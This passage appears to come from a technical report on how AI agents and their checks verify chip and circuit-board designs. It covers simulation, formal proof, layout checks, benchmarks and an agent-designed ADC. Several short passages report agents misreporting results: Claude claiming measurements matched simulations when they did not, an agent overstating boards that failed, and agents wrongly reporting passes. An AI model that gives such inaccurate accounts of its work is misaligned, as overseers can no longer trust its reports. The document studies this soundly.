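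Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that mutation scores are limited by how realistic the inserted faults are. A testbench that catches every swapped operator may still miss a bug caused by the designer misunderstanding the specification.

### When a model writes the testbench

Feedback from the simulator can improve a testbench's inputs, since coverage shows whether a new test reached new code. That feedback can't show whether the expected outputs are correct.

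Many systems get the expected outputs from a reference model, a second program that calculates what the circuit should do. If a language model writes both the circuit and the reference model, both can contain the same mistake. Suppose a specification asks for a counter that "counts to 10 and starts again". The customer means 1 to 10, but the language model reads it as 0 to 10. It then writes a circuit and a reference model that both have eleven steps, so every comparison passes, even with full coverage.

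Letting the model read the design before writing the test makes this worse. If the code for an adder subtracts, the model may conclude that the circuit is meant to subtract and write a test that expects subtraction. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in formal verification, where a tool can prove a wrong property about a faulty design if the property was derived from that design.

AgentDV avoids part of the problem by using a fixed program, rather than the language model, to take the expected register values from the register map. If the design returns a different value, the system keeps the failed test as a possible bug. This protection covers the registers but not the arithmetic behind them.

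Rules for accepting generated tests can also exclude tests that would reveal bugs. TestGen-LLM, a system at Meta described in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, keeps a test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. This is sensible for protecting working software against later changes, but it would discard a test that fails because the software already has a bug. Other systems avoid weak tests by using mutation, which inserts faults into the code. MuTAP shows the model which inserted faults its tests missed, and Meta's ACH creates particular kinds of fault and then generates tests to catch them.

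### Formal proof

Formal verification covers the inputs that simulation leaves out. An engineer writes a property, such as "whenever the two numbers are equal, the output is 1". A tool combines the design and the negation of the property into one logical formula, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. For the broken comparator, any pair of equal numbers does so, and the tool returns one as a counterexample. If no such values exist, the property holds for all 2¹²⁸ pairs.

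This approach also suits faults in control logic. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) pairs a language model with a model checker, a formal tool that explores a circuit's possible states. One kind of fault inserted in the study breaks a pair of nested conditions. The correct code tests whether requested data is in a cache, a fast local memory, and, if it is, whether the processor has changed it. The faulty version runs the second test when the data is not in the cache, which is still legal code that a compiler would accept.

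Proof becomes difficult as circuits grow, because every added storage bit doubles the number of possible states, and the solver may run out of time. A common compromise, bounded model checking, examines only a fixed number of clock cycles. If the limit is 20 cycles, it can't find a bug that appears when a counter passes 255, unless the check starts with the counter close to 255.

The result also depends on the property. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every request gets an answer within three cycles but accidentally adds an assumption that rules out all requests. The tool will prove the property because there are no requests to answer. Zheng and colleagues warn that tools can prove weak, empty or misunderstood properties as well as useful ones, so the circuit may be wrong even though the proof is valid.

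### Layout checks and extracted wiring

DRC gives an agent unusually clear feedback by reporting where a fault is and which rule it breaks, but the agent may still fail to fix the fault. *WeaveBench* (2026), which tests agents that use graphical programs, asked them to route a board with five chips in KiCad until DRC reported no errors. Claude Opus 4.7 produced genuine design files and screenshots, but its board still had 29 places where copper features were too close together.

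A full design rule check (DRC) of a large chip is slow. Siemens, which sells chip design software, advertises a tool that shows violations as it finds them, so engineers can start debugging before the check ends. An agent that needs a complete report for each repair would get few attempts per day.

LVS can't find a mistake in the schematic itself. If the schematic connects an amplifier's output to the wrong pin and the layout has the same connection, LVS passes.

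Simulation after parasitic extraction can detect a loss of speed that DRC and LVS miss, but it is slow. Extraction can add thousands of tiny resistors and capacitors to a circuit with a few dozen transistors, and SPICE then has to solve for all of them at every time step. The result still depends on the device models, so the simulation won't show an op-amp's input offset if the models omit it.

### Why circuit boards are harder to check than Verilog

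Verilog code describes what a digital circuit does, so a simulator can run it. A board's schematic mostly shows how the pins of bought parts connect and says little about what happens inside them, so simulating the board requires a model of every part. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that boards with microcontrollers, sensors and power supplies often lack such models. A small wiring error may then be found only when somebody builds a prototype.

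ERC can confirm that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit in the datasheet (Dumont, Herbert et al., 2026, *DRCY*). On many chips, a low voltage on this pin stops the processor, so if an engineer wires the pin straight to ground, the microcontroller never starts, even though the schematic passes ERC.

SPICE calculates what a given netlist does, so it cannot detect pin numbers that don't match the physical part. If the symbol for a voltage regulator has its input and output pins swapped, a simulation can show the circuit working even though the board won't.

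The missing information is usually in the datasheets, so several systems check the schematic against those. Zou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PCBSchemaGen*, turn each datasheet into a short set of rules. A language model gives every pin one of 32 roles, such as a power input, and fills in four kinds of rule about how pins may connect. This happens once per part. A fixed program with no language model then checks each proposed schematic in five layers:

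1. It looks for basic electrical faults, much as ERC does.
2. It checks that connected pins have compatible roles.
3. It checks that parts of the circuit match the templates for their type.
4. It looks for the overall arrangement that the circuit should have, such as the pair of switches in a common type of power converter.
5. It checks the power connections.

The program returns a score between 0 and 1 and identifies the pins or rules at fault. The model then gets up to three chances to repair the schematic. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0 percent of attempts on 62 tasks written for the study and 79.3 percent on 165 tasks taken from open-source schematics. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, passed 81.3 percent and 69.8 percent on the same two sets.

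"Passed" here means the program accepted the schematic. To test its accuracy, Zou and colleagues had senior board engineers judge 300 schematics without seeing the program's results. The engineers found faults in 6.7 percent of the accepted schematics and approved 2.7 percent of the rejected ones. Using only the ERC layer raised the pass rate by 10 to 13 percentage points, because that layer accepted schematics that the others would have rejected.

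These are good results for a check that needs neither a simulation nor a known correct answer. But the model that designs the circuit and the program that checks it receive the same datasheet rules, so if the first step assigns the wrong role to a pin, the design and the check can both be wrong in the same way.

King and colleagues instead use a second language model to review each schematic after ERC. This model checks for faults such as missing support components or swapped signals and sends a list of them to the designing agent. Their best model produced a correct schematic on the first attempt 90 percent of the time across 20 tasks, and 72 percent of the time on the hardest ones. They say the second model judges whether a schematic is plausible but does not verify it, and they still expect an expert to inspect the result.

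### DRCY as a reviewer

AllSpice's DRCY reviews schematics drawn by people. It divides each page into functional groups, such as a voltage regulator and the components around it, then finds the datasheets and extracts the relevant specifications. Several copies of a reviewing agent examine each group pin by pin. Another agent compares their findings, giving more weight to those that recur and checking the rest against the datasheet. Reviewing a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different parts takes less than 20 minutes.

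Dumont and colleagues give no accuracy figures. AllSpice's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* (2026) describes a two-week trial at a US defence electronics manufacturer, with 11 design reviews and 12 engineers in each. DRCY flagged 26 issues. Four were real faults that had already passed human review, and DRCY also found all the errors the engineers had planted. AllSpice doesn't report how many errors they planted or how many of the 26 issues were false alarms. It says DRCY sometimes used the wrong datasheet or misread one, and flagged parts the engineers had left out on purpose. Full runs on designs of more than 150 pages could take hours.

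This is a vendor's account of one customer, so it shows that DRCY can find faults people miss, but not how often. Fixed rules can also go further than basic ERC. Siemens sells a schematic checker that tests reset pins and looks for swapped communication lines and symbols that don't match the datasheet. DRCY's advantage is that it can read an unfamiliar datasheet without somebody writing the rules first.

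How the agent receives the schematic also matters. The developer of another KiCad review tool wrote on Hacker News that Claude invented pin numbers when it read the design files directly. The problem mostly disappeared after the developer wrote programs to extract the data first.

### EDA Bench

*EDA Bench* tests how well agents produce a complete board. Its 35 tasks range from small connector boards to large boards that carry a computer module. Each agent gets a written request and a working copy of KiCad, and must deliver a complete project with the copper routed. The agents may search the web, where the original designs are public.

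A grading program the agents can't see then puts each project through a chain of checks:

1. It reads the KiCad files, and gives a score of zero if it can't.
2. It runs ERC and DRC.
3. It extracts the connectors, pads and routed copper from the layout.
4. It matches the board's external connections with a list of what each one should do.
5. It simulates test signals at those connections in SPICE, including the effects of the copper tracks, and looks for short circuits.
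6. It combines the measurements into a score between 0 and 1, with a low upper limit for boards that have serious faults, such as swapped pins or missing circuitry.

An agent may use a different internal design from the original as long as the board's external behavior is correct. In the benchmark's own tests of the grader, all 35 original boards scored 1, and versions with essential parts removed scored at most 0.15. Boards deliberately damaged in other ways, such as with missing tracks or signals shorted to ground, also scored low.

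The agents did badly. The weighted score in the table counts harder tasks more, and a project is readable if the grader could open and evaluate it.

| Agent | Weighted score | Plain average | Readable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 1.24% | 1.43% | 31 of 35 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, medium | 2.79% | 3.14% | 35 of 35 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, high | 2.93% | 2.29% | 11 of 35 |
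| Codex, GPT-5.5, extra high | 4.58% | 5.00% | 21 of 35 |
| Pi, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13% | 0.86% | 1 of 35 |
| Pi, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0 of 35 |

At medium effort, Codex delivered a readable project for all 35 boards, but its plain average score was 3.14 percent. Counting full marks as 1, the 35 scores add up to 1.1, so at most one board earned full marks. The same is true at extra high effort, where the scores add up to 1.75. The scores in every other row add up to less than 1, so no board in those rows earned full marks. At least 97 of the 99 readable projects the agents produced therefore fell short of full marks.

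The boards often had the right connectors with plausible labels, but the copper behind them was wrong. Some pads weren't connected to anything, and some signals were split into separate pieces that should have been joined. Other boards had swapped pins or lacked necessary chips. Opening the file or looking at a picture of the board would reveal few of these faults.

Without web access, Codex produced no readable projects in six further runs using GPT-5.5 and two smaller or older OpenAI models. The agents with web access may therefore have relied partly on finding and adapting the original designs.

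Even a board with a high score might not have been ready to sell, because the simulations use generic models of the chips and the grader doesn't check heat, radio interference or safety. The results date from May 2026, so they don't cover the stronger AI models released since. In September, OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra operating KiCad from start to finish, but Quilter, which makes board layout software, notes that the announcement included no benchmark of board design.

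### Measuring the real circuit

An agent can also measure a real circuit if it has access to a measuring instrument. In April 2026, Lucas Gerads, posting as _fizz_buzz_ in *Show HN* (2026), described connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a SPICE simulator and an oscilloscope. The agent could simulate a circuit, use the oscilloscope to record how a voltage in the real one changed over time, and compare the results.

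Gerads draws the circuit and gives Claude the netlist, which is usually quicker than describing the circuit in words. Gerads wrote on Hacker News that the biggest benefit is quickly verifying that the simulation and the hardware do the same thing. The setup also works for programming a microcontroller on the board. Claude changes the code, reads the resulting signal from the oscilloscope and corrects its mistakes. Gerads gives Claude a list of the microcontroller's pins in advance because it otherwise wastes time on the wrong one.

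Another commenter used Claude Code with SPICE simulations to design boards and reported that none of the boards worked, though the agent had made extravagant claims about what they could do. Without details of the circuits, we cannot tell whether the simulations were wrong or the agent ignored them.

Gerads found that even with an oscilloscope attached, Claude sometimes claimed that a measurement matched the simulation when it obviously didn't, so he does not let it build things entirely by itself. The oscilloscope supplied the right data, but Claude still decided whether the circuit passed. A short script could instead subtract one waveform from the other and reject the circuit if the difference exceeds a set limit.

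## How much simulation and tool feedback improve the results

Gerads's agent had an oscilloscope and still misjudged some of the measurements, so giving an agent a check does not guarantee a better circuit. The reliability formula for the loop leaves this problem out because it assumes every new attempt is as good as the first. Researchers can measure how much feedback helps by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the check results, and changing nothing else. Several groups have tried this on circuits, but most changed something else too.

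### Verilog with and without tools

In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) tested models on Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), a benchmark for writing, debugging and verifying Verilog. On the part its developers intended for agents that can work from a command line, each model first answered from a single prompt without tools, then did the same tasks as an agent that could read and edit files, compile Verilog and simulate it.

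The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last two columns come from revised versions of the agent, which the researchers ran with only four of the models.

| Model | No tools | Basic tools | Structured prompt | Structured prompt and extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 | – | – |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 42.0 | 45.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
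| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 23.9 |
| MiniMax | 23.9 | 23.6 | – | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4 | 16.3 | 20.7 | 22.8 |

Basic tools helped Claude and Codex, hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi, and made little difference to the other three. Some of these changes are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 92 tasks, which would mean Codex gained only three or four tasks.

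Besides feedback, the two conditions differed in how the model received its inputs and submitted its answer. Without tools, the model received the specification and all the relevant files in its prompt. With tools, it received only the request and had to find the files itself, then use shell commands to write its answer into the right file, because the harness did not accept Verilog in a message. A model that understood the circuit could still fail because it never opened the specification.

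Crashes account for much of the drop in scores with basic tools, where 39.1 percent of Kimi's runs and 9.1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's crashed before the agent finished. If none of those runs produced a correct design, Kimi solved 35.7 percent of the tasks it completed and Gemini 46.6 percent, which is close to what each scored without tools. The crashed tasks may have been harder than average, so these figures probably overstate the agents' ability slightly. In one crash, the simulation of a random-number generator printed so much output that the conversation exceeded Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

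The structured prompt made the agent read every file, write a plan, carry out only that plan and run a list of checks before finishing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's crash rate fell to 1.7 percent and its score recovered. Kimi also crashed less often, but its score stayed well below what it was without tools. Adding a lint program and a synthesis program then changed no model's score by more than 2.2 points.

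Yubeaton and colleagues conclude that weak reasoning about Verilog limits the models more than a shortage of tools does. In most failed runs, the agent finished normally and submitted a wrong design, which supports this conclusion. But lint and synthesis don't test what a circuit does, so their small effect doesn't show that a better functional test would also have helped little.

Simulation is a functional test, and it was more common in successful runs. With basic tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated its design in 27.2 percent of correct runs and 7.8 percent of incorrect ones. With the structured prompt, the figures were 64.2 and 40.9 percent. This correlation doesn't show that simulation improved the results, because an agent may be more likely to reach simulation on easy tasks that it would have solved anyway. GLM-4.7 simulated in 96.7 percent of its runs and still failed most of the tasks.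 To measure the effect of simulation, the researchers would have to require it in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The confound would also affect a new model, because hiding the files from one side of the comparison tests file searching as well as feedback.

### Feedback while routing a board

Board routing allows a cleaner test. *PCBWORLD* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) let language models use KiCad's routing operations, such as starting a track at a pad or extending it to a chosen point. The main comparison used 99 small boards from open-source projects. A board counted as a clean pass if every connection was complete and the design rule check (DRC) found no errors.

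Each model worked in three modes. In the interactive mode, it received the updated board and any rule violations after every operation. In the planned mode, it wrote the whole sequence of the same operations in advance, and KiCad then carried it out. In the direct mode, it wrote the coordinates of the copper straight into the board file. Each model had five attempts per board, and the evaluator kept the best one.

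| Model | Direct | Planned | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 19% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0% | 18% | 30% |

The important comparison is between the planned and interactive modes, because the model had the same operations in both. GPT-5.4 completed 81 percent of the required connections in the planned mode and 91 percent in the interactive mode. Rule violations changed much more, falling from an average of 16.3 per board to 1.3. Without feedback, the model could usually join the right pads, but it couldn't keep tracks far enough from other copper.

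On ten medium-sized boards, none of the language models achieved a clean pass, even with feedback after every operation. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) got much better results by changing what the model had to decide. In its loop, an ordinary program first chooses the pads to join, the order of the connections and a rough corridor for each one. KiCad's router then draws the tracks and tries local detours when something is in the way.

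The language model is used only when a connection still fails. It receives pictures of the board, a record of the attempts, the last point the track reached and the likely obstacles. It can then change the order, the endpoints or the corridor, while the harness preserves accepted tracks elsewhere on the board. The table gives the percentage of clean passes for this planning loop and for the interactive mode, in which the model chooses every operation.

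| Boards | Interactive, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Planning loop, no language model | Planning loop, Haiku 5.5 | Planning loop, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 synthetic | 63.3 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 small | 34.3 | 53.5 | 92.9 | 94.9 |
| 10 medium | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 large | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

On the small boards, Haiku did worse when it chose every operation than the program did without a language model. But Haiku raised the program's score from 53.5 to 92.9 percent when it dealt only with the failures. Across all 247 boards, this planning loop made 172 model calls and cost $4.77, while the interactive mode made 22,529 calls and cost $20.72. The model got feedback much less often in the planning loop, but each report concerned a decision it was good at making.

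The comparison may overstate the language model's contribution, because the version without one had no other way to revise its plan, and fixed rules might have recovered part of the difference. The medium-board results include retries after failed model responses and a program that tidied the track angles. Zhang and colleagues also found fully connected boards on which the agent had ignored differential pairs, which are two tracks that carry one signal between them and need to run together. The clean-pass test did not penalise the agent for ignoring these pairs.

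### Making sense of a failed check

A check can report a fault correctly without helping the agent understand it. For instance, a formal tool's counterexample may list many signals over many clock cycles. *DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent would prove more properties if it could investigate such failures by running its own experiments.

In the Duet study, GPT-5 had to prove ten properties of a chip design. The baseline agent wrote a formal test, ran it in Jasper, a commercial tool, read the report and tried again until it succeeded or reached its limit. The Duet agent could also run small simulations, try to prove simpler properties and turn a counterexample into a simulation that reproduced it. Because both agents had feedback, the study measures the value of adding these experiments.

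The baseline agent proved three properties and the Duet agent proved six. Of the additional three, the baseline failed to prove two, and its proof of the third was vacuous, like a proof about requests that can never arrive. The Duet agent reproduced at least one counterexample for each of these three properties, and seven for one of them.

In one example from the paper, a simulation helped an agent correct its description of a circuit for I²C, a two-wire connection between chips. I²C allows clock stretching, in which a chip holds the clock wire low to make the other chip wait. The agent's first description, based on reading the Verilog, left out a timing condition for this feature. The agent wrote a simulation that should have triggered clock stretching, saw that nothing happened and worked out that it had probably raised the clock too early. It then added the missing condition.

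Ten properties of one design is a small sample. Three results improved and none got worse, but if the two agents were equally good, all three changes would still favour Duet one time in eight. The Duet agent also had more tools to run, which gave it more chances to get information, and Smith and colleagues did not give the baseline agent extra attempts to make up for this.

Background knowledge also affects what an agent can do with a result. In *AaLLM*, Habib, Hart and Fayazi (2026) built a system that chooses transistor sizes and other component values for analog circuits. One agent diagnoses each SPICE result, another checks whether progress has stalled over several rounds, and a third changes the values. They tested the system on an amplifier that needed a gain of at least 200 and a unity-gain bandwidth (the frequency at which the gain has fallen to 1) of at least 5 megahertz. They then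 removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives averages, with the gains converted from decibels.

| Version | Rounds used, out of 20 | Gain | Unity-gain bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.3 | 343 | 19.5 MHz |
| No retrieval from reference texts | 17.3 | 254 | 11.2 MHz |
| No advice on circuit physics | 15.3 | 136 | 10.1 MHz |
| No rule that paired transistors must match | 20.0 | 39 | 5.1 MHz |

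Every version received SPICE results, but two missed the required gain on average. Without the matching rule, the agents used all 20 rounds and still ended with a gain of 39. A report that the gain is too low doesn't help much if the agent then unbalances the pair of transistors at the input. Habib and colleagues tested no version without the simulator, so their experiment can't show how much SPICE itself contributed. They also tested only one amplifier.

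Sometimes the right response to a failure is to change the circuit instead of its component values. *AnalogSAGE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an op-amp whose phase margin was still too small after a program had searched for good component values. Phase margin measures how far an amplifier is from oscillating when part of its output returns to its input. The agent read an analysis of the failure, searched a library of design literature for remedies, and added a resistor in series with a capacitor. The final design had a phase margin of 63.8 degrees, above the required 60.

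Wang and colleagues report an overall pass rate ten times that of existing systems on ten op-amp tasks. The systems differ in memory, circuit libraries and search methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation feedback.

### Repair or a fresh attempt

An agent that gets feedback usually also gets more attempts, and extra attempts can help even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues), which introduced the EngDesign benchmark, reports results from ten rounds of the benchmark's feedback protocol on 71 tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached a pass rate of almost 60 percent. Its single-attempt average on the full set of 101 tasks was 34.4 percent.

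Repetition alone could explain part of that rise. Guo and colleagues also gave o3 three separate attempts at each task without feedback. Its average pass rate was 34.4 percent, and of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed 61 percent all three times and the rest once or twice. It must therefore have passed between 40 and 46 percent of all tasks at least once. Three attempts without feedback would have raised the pass rate to that level if the evaluator accepted any success. Ten such attempts would have raised it further, but nobody ran them, so how much the feedback contributed is unknown.

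A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. Suppose a fresh attempt costs one unit and passes with probability p, while a repair costs r units and passes with probability q. After spending r units, the chance of still having no working design is (1 − p)ʳ with fresh attempts and 1 − q with a repair. Repair is therefore the better use of the money when

1 − q < (1 − p)ʳ

A repair often uses more tokens than a fresh attempt because the model has to read the old design and the log as well as the specification. If it uses twice as many and a fresh attempt passes 30 percent of the time, the repair must succeed more than 51 percent of the time to beat two fresh attempts. On a hard task, where a fresh attempt passes 2 percent of the time, the repair must succeed only about 4 percent of the time. Feedback is therefore most valuable on tasks that the model almost never gets right on a fresh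 attempt, provided the model can use the feedback.

Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this kind of comparison on Python programming problems with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. Once they accounted for the extra computation that repair requires, repair often had only a modest advantage over fresh attempts, and sometimes none. It worked better when a stronger model explained what had gone wrong. Those models are now very old, but the experiment had the control that the circuit studies lack.

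The routing experiment comes fairly close to such a control. GPT-5.4 got a clean pass on 42 percent of the small boards with one interactive attempt, compared with 19 percent for the best of five planned attempts. The smaller models did slightly better with five planned attempts than with one interactive attempt. GPT-5.4-mini scored 19 percent rather than 13, and GPT-5.4-nano scored 18 percent rather than 15.

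Interactive attempts used far more tokens than plans written in one go, however. Song and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 used about 425,000 tokens on an average interactive attempt, because it had to process the board again before every operation. With the same number of tokens, it could have made many more than five planned attempts, and some of those might have passed. Choosing the best of them would still require a DRC on every finished board, so fresh attempts depend on an outside check as much as repair does.

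*Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents PostEDA-Bench, a benchmark of 145 tasks in which agents fix rule violations in chip layouts or tune a chip's speed, power and area. The open model Gemma-4-31B had a higher success rate on all four groups of tasks when it used a method called Reflexion, in which it attempted a task, wrote a note about what it had learned and started again from the original files with only that note.

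| Tasks | One attempt | Two attempts with a note | Ceiling for two independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that the researchers inserted | 82.0% | 91.0% | 96.8% |
| Violations that design tools left behind | 28.0% | 44.7% | 48.1% |
| Tuning for one target | 64.6% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| Tuning for several targets | 11.0% | 21.0% | 20.8% |

The last column is calculated from the first, not measured. It assumes that every task in a group has the same chance p of success, in which case two independent attempts would solve 1 − (1 − p)² of them. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a second attempt adds little on those that are nearly certain or nearly hopeless, so the calculated figure is an upper limit. Three of the four Reflexion results are below this limit and the fourth matches it, so a second attempt without a note might have done as well.

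A second attempt without the note might have done much worse. Liu and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers very similar, so the second attempt could easily have repeated the first. They credit the note because the two attempts together beat one attempt with the same limit on actions, but testing a second attempt without the note would have settled the question. They also describe the limit inconsistently. In an appendix on the tuning tasks, they describe the two attempts as sharing one limit, which would make the improvement more impressive.

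For analog circuits, Habib and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one, Atelier, under matched time limits. Atelier leaves the component values to a numerical optimiser, which proposes new values based on how earlier ones scored. In two runs on each of four circuits, the newer system met the specification all eight times and Atelier four times. The newer system needed 910 simulations, compared with 2,540 for Atelier. This fits the idea that interpreting a result can replace many trials, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

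### When feedback helps, does nothing or harms

Feedback helps most when it gives the agent a fact it lacked and can act on immediately. On PostEDA-Bench, agents normally receive the name of the broken rule, the coordinates and a text description of the nearby shapes. Liu and colleagues also gave four models a picture of the layout, and no score fell. Qwen3.5-122B gained the most, going from 51.5 to 65.0 percent on the inserted violations. GPT-5 and Gemma, which already did well from text alone, gained little.

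Accurate feedback helps much less when a repair needs several coordinated changes. Liu and colleagues tested models on violations that design tools had left behind. The three models they examined in detail fixed 57 to 63 percent of the violations that needed one edit, but only 2 to 18 percent of those that needed several. In both cases, the agents could rerun the design rule check (DRC). It showed which rule the layout still broke, but not that they had to move one wire before they could widen another.

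More rounds of feedback can't make up for missing knowledge either. None of the models Guo and colleagues tested passed an analog chip task in a single attempt, and the models still failed these tasks after ten rounds. On PostEDA-Bench, Gemma's results on the easier tasks levelled off as the limit on actions rose, but its results on the harder ones were still improving at the highest limit tested.

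Feedback does harm when handling it uses up resources the agent needs for the design, as with the simulation log that crashed Gemini. It can also discourage useful experiments. Liu and colleagues added a second agent that reviewed each action before the first agent could carry it out. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on the inserted violations by 15 points but lowered GPT-5's from 84.5 to 60.5 percent. Gemma's score on tuning for a single target fell from 64.6 to 42.3 percent. They suggest that the reviewer pushed the agent towards cautious changes when the agent needed to try a wide range of settings and measure the results.

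Agents can also improve a measurement that missed its target while worsening others that were already good enough. When Liu and colleagues set several targets at once, Qwen3.5-27B solved none of the tasks, and its average improvement score was −39 percent, where 100 percent means reaching every target. It had worked on the missed target and made the other measurements worse.

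## An analog-to-digital converter designed by agents

Agents also made one measurement worse while fixing another in a much longer project. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had agents design the same analog-to-digital converter three times, from different starting material each time. Two of the designs met the specification in simulation. The third missed it by 0.1 decibels under typical conditions and by more under others. Yoshioka describes the work in enough detail to show how the agents found faults and how they wrongly reported passes.

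The title is a play on "vibe coding", in which people tell a model what they want and run its code without reading it closely. Vibe tapeout extends this to chip design, from the specification to manufacturing-ready data.

### How the converter works

An analog-to-digital converter turns a voltage into a number. This one uses successive approximation, which works like weighing an object on a balance scale. *ADC Architectures II* (Kester, 2008), a tutorial from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the example of a 45-pound object and weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 pounds. The 32-pound weight goes on first and stays, because the object is heavier. Adding the 16 makes 48, which is too much, so the 16 comes off. The 8 and the 4 stay, the 2 comes off and the 1 stays. Writing 1 for each weight that stays and 0 for each that comes off gives 101101, which is 45 in binary.

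On the chip, capacitors, each twice as large as the next, replace the weights, and a comparator replaces the balance. An 11-bit converter makes 11 comparisons to distinguish 2,048 (2¹¹) levels. A capacitor's weight depends on its share of the total capacitance, so stray capacitance from the wiring can make the weights wrong.

To test a converter, an engineer feeds in a pure sine wave and splits the output into frequencies. The part at the sine wave's own frequency is the signal. Everything else counts as error, except a constant shift. The signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio (SNDR) compares the two:

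SNDR in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(signal / error)

At 60 decibels, the signal is 1,000 times as large as the error. Even a perfect converter makes errors, because it must round to the nearest level. Analog Devices' *Defining and Testing Dynamic Parameters in High-Speed ADCs, Part 1* gives the resulting limit for an N-bit converter as 6.02N + 1.76 decibels, or about 68 decibels for 11 bits.

Yoshioka asked for an 11-bit converter that takes 5.12 million samples per second, uses at most 450 microwatts and occupies at most 0.14 square millimetres. Its SNDR had to be at least 60 decibels, which a perfect converter of about 9.7 bits would achieve, and the strongest unwanted frequency had to be at least 70 decibels below the signal. The design had to meet these figures after parasitic extraction, with an input 1 decibel below the full range.

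### Who did what

Each of the three designs had its own design agent, running Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent wrote programs that generated the schematic and layout, rather than editing them directly, and revised those programs after each round of checks. A round took from a few minutes to tens of minutes, and the agents went through tens to hundreds of rounds. They could read only their own folders and the shared tools.

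A supervising agent, also a language model, ran the experiment but gave no design advice. It recalculated the SNDR from the simulated waveforms and reran DRC and LVS instead of relying on the numbers the design agents reported. It also read the tool logs to confirm that no agent had looked at another's files. If a design agent got stuck, the supervising agent could call in a helper agent based on a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Yoshioka set the specification and the deadlines, and logged any help beyond the standard instructions as an intervention.

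Those standard instructions contained a lot of expertise, so even an agent that finished with no interventions had a human designer's guidance. Before layout, all three agents received a designer's advice on placing the capacitors and wiring the reference voltage. After layout, they had to check a picture of the result for wasted space and asymmetry. After the first simulation with extracted parasitics, they had to explain any lost performance by changing one thing at a time. Before finishing, they had to list faults that DRC and LVS can't detect and check for each one. Yoshioka points out that all of this could have gone into the first prompt, since none of it depended on how the design was going.

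### Three starting points

One agent received a reference design adapted from a converter that Yoshioka's group had designed for an older 65-nanometre process. It included the arrangement of the blocks, the relative transistor sizes and the design notes, but no layout file and no figures specific to the old process. A second agent received only the specification. The third received the specification and a prescribed procedure: write a simple functional model of every block, divide the specification among the blocks, and test each block before joining them.

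All three worked on SKY130, a 130-nanometre process with public device models and design rules. Transistors vary from batch to batch, so the simulator has separate models for typical, slow and fast ones, cases that chip designers call corners. Signoff in the table means final acceptance of the layout.

| | Reference design | Specification only | Prescribed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNDR of the schematic | 66.0 dB | 61.2 dB | 66.8 dB |
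| First SNDR after extraction | 57.7 dB | 52.2 dB | 53.9 dB |
| Final SNDR, typical corner | 63.7 dB | 59.9 dB | 62.0 dB |
| Final SNDR, slow corner | 64.7 dB | No valid result | 60.1 dB |
| Final SNDR, fast corner | 64.2 dB | 55.4 dB | 63.3 dB |
| Final power | 308 µW | 384 µW | 308 µW |
| Area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
| Time to a working schematic | 4.2 hours | 5.1 hours | 2.2 hours |
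| Time for the first layout | 0.9 hours | 8.9 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Total time to signoff | 18.9 hours | Not reached | 26.8 hours |
| Interventions | None | Four pieces of human advice, helper agent | Helper agent |

The reference design made little difference to the schematic. The agent with the prescribed procedure did slightly better without a reference, and took half as long. The reference helped in layout, where the agent that had it copied the old arrangement of blocks. The other two agents had to choose the block positions and capacitor sizes themselves, and they left too much room for wiring. Even the largest layout was well within the area limit, so the specification alone gave them little reason to make their layouts smaller.

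The agent given only the specification got stuck early because the switch that captures the input voltage was distorting it. Yoshioka advised it to test constant and slowly rising inputs, reconsider the switch, try a range of switch sizes and build a separate test for the switch. The schematic then passed by 1.2 decibels, but the first layout lowered the result by 9 decibels.

The final result of 59.9 decibels narrowly missed the target, with about 2 percent more error power than the limit allows. The other corners were much worse. With fast transistors, the error power was nearly three times the limit. With slow ones, a conversion needed 134.5 nanoseconds but had only 97.7. The helper agent tried to fix the timing by shrinking the capacitors, but this made the wiring capacitance larger relative to them, which shifted their weights and lowered the SNDR at the typical corner. Wong found similar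 trouble across six agents, which struggled to keep improvements they had made and to repair faults they had diagnosed.

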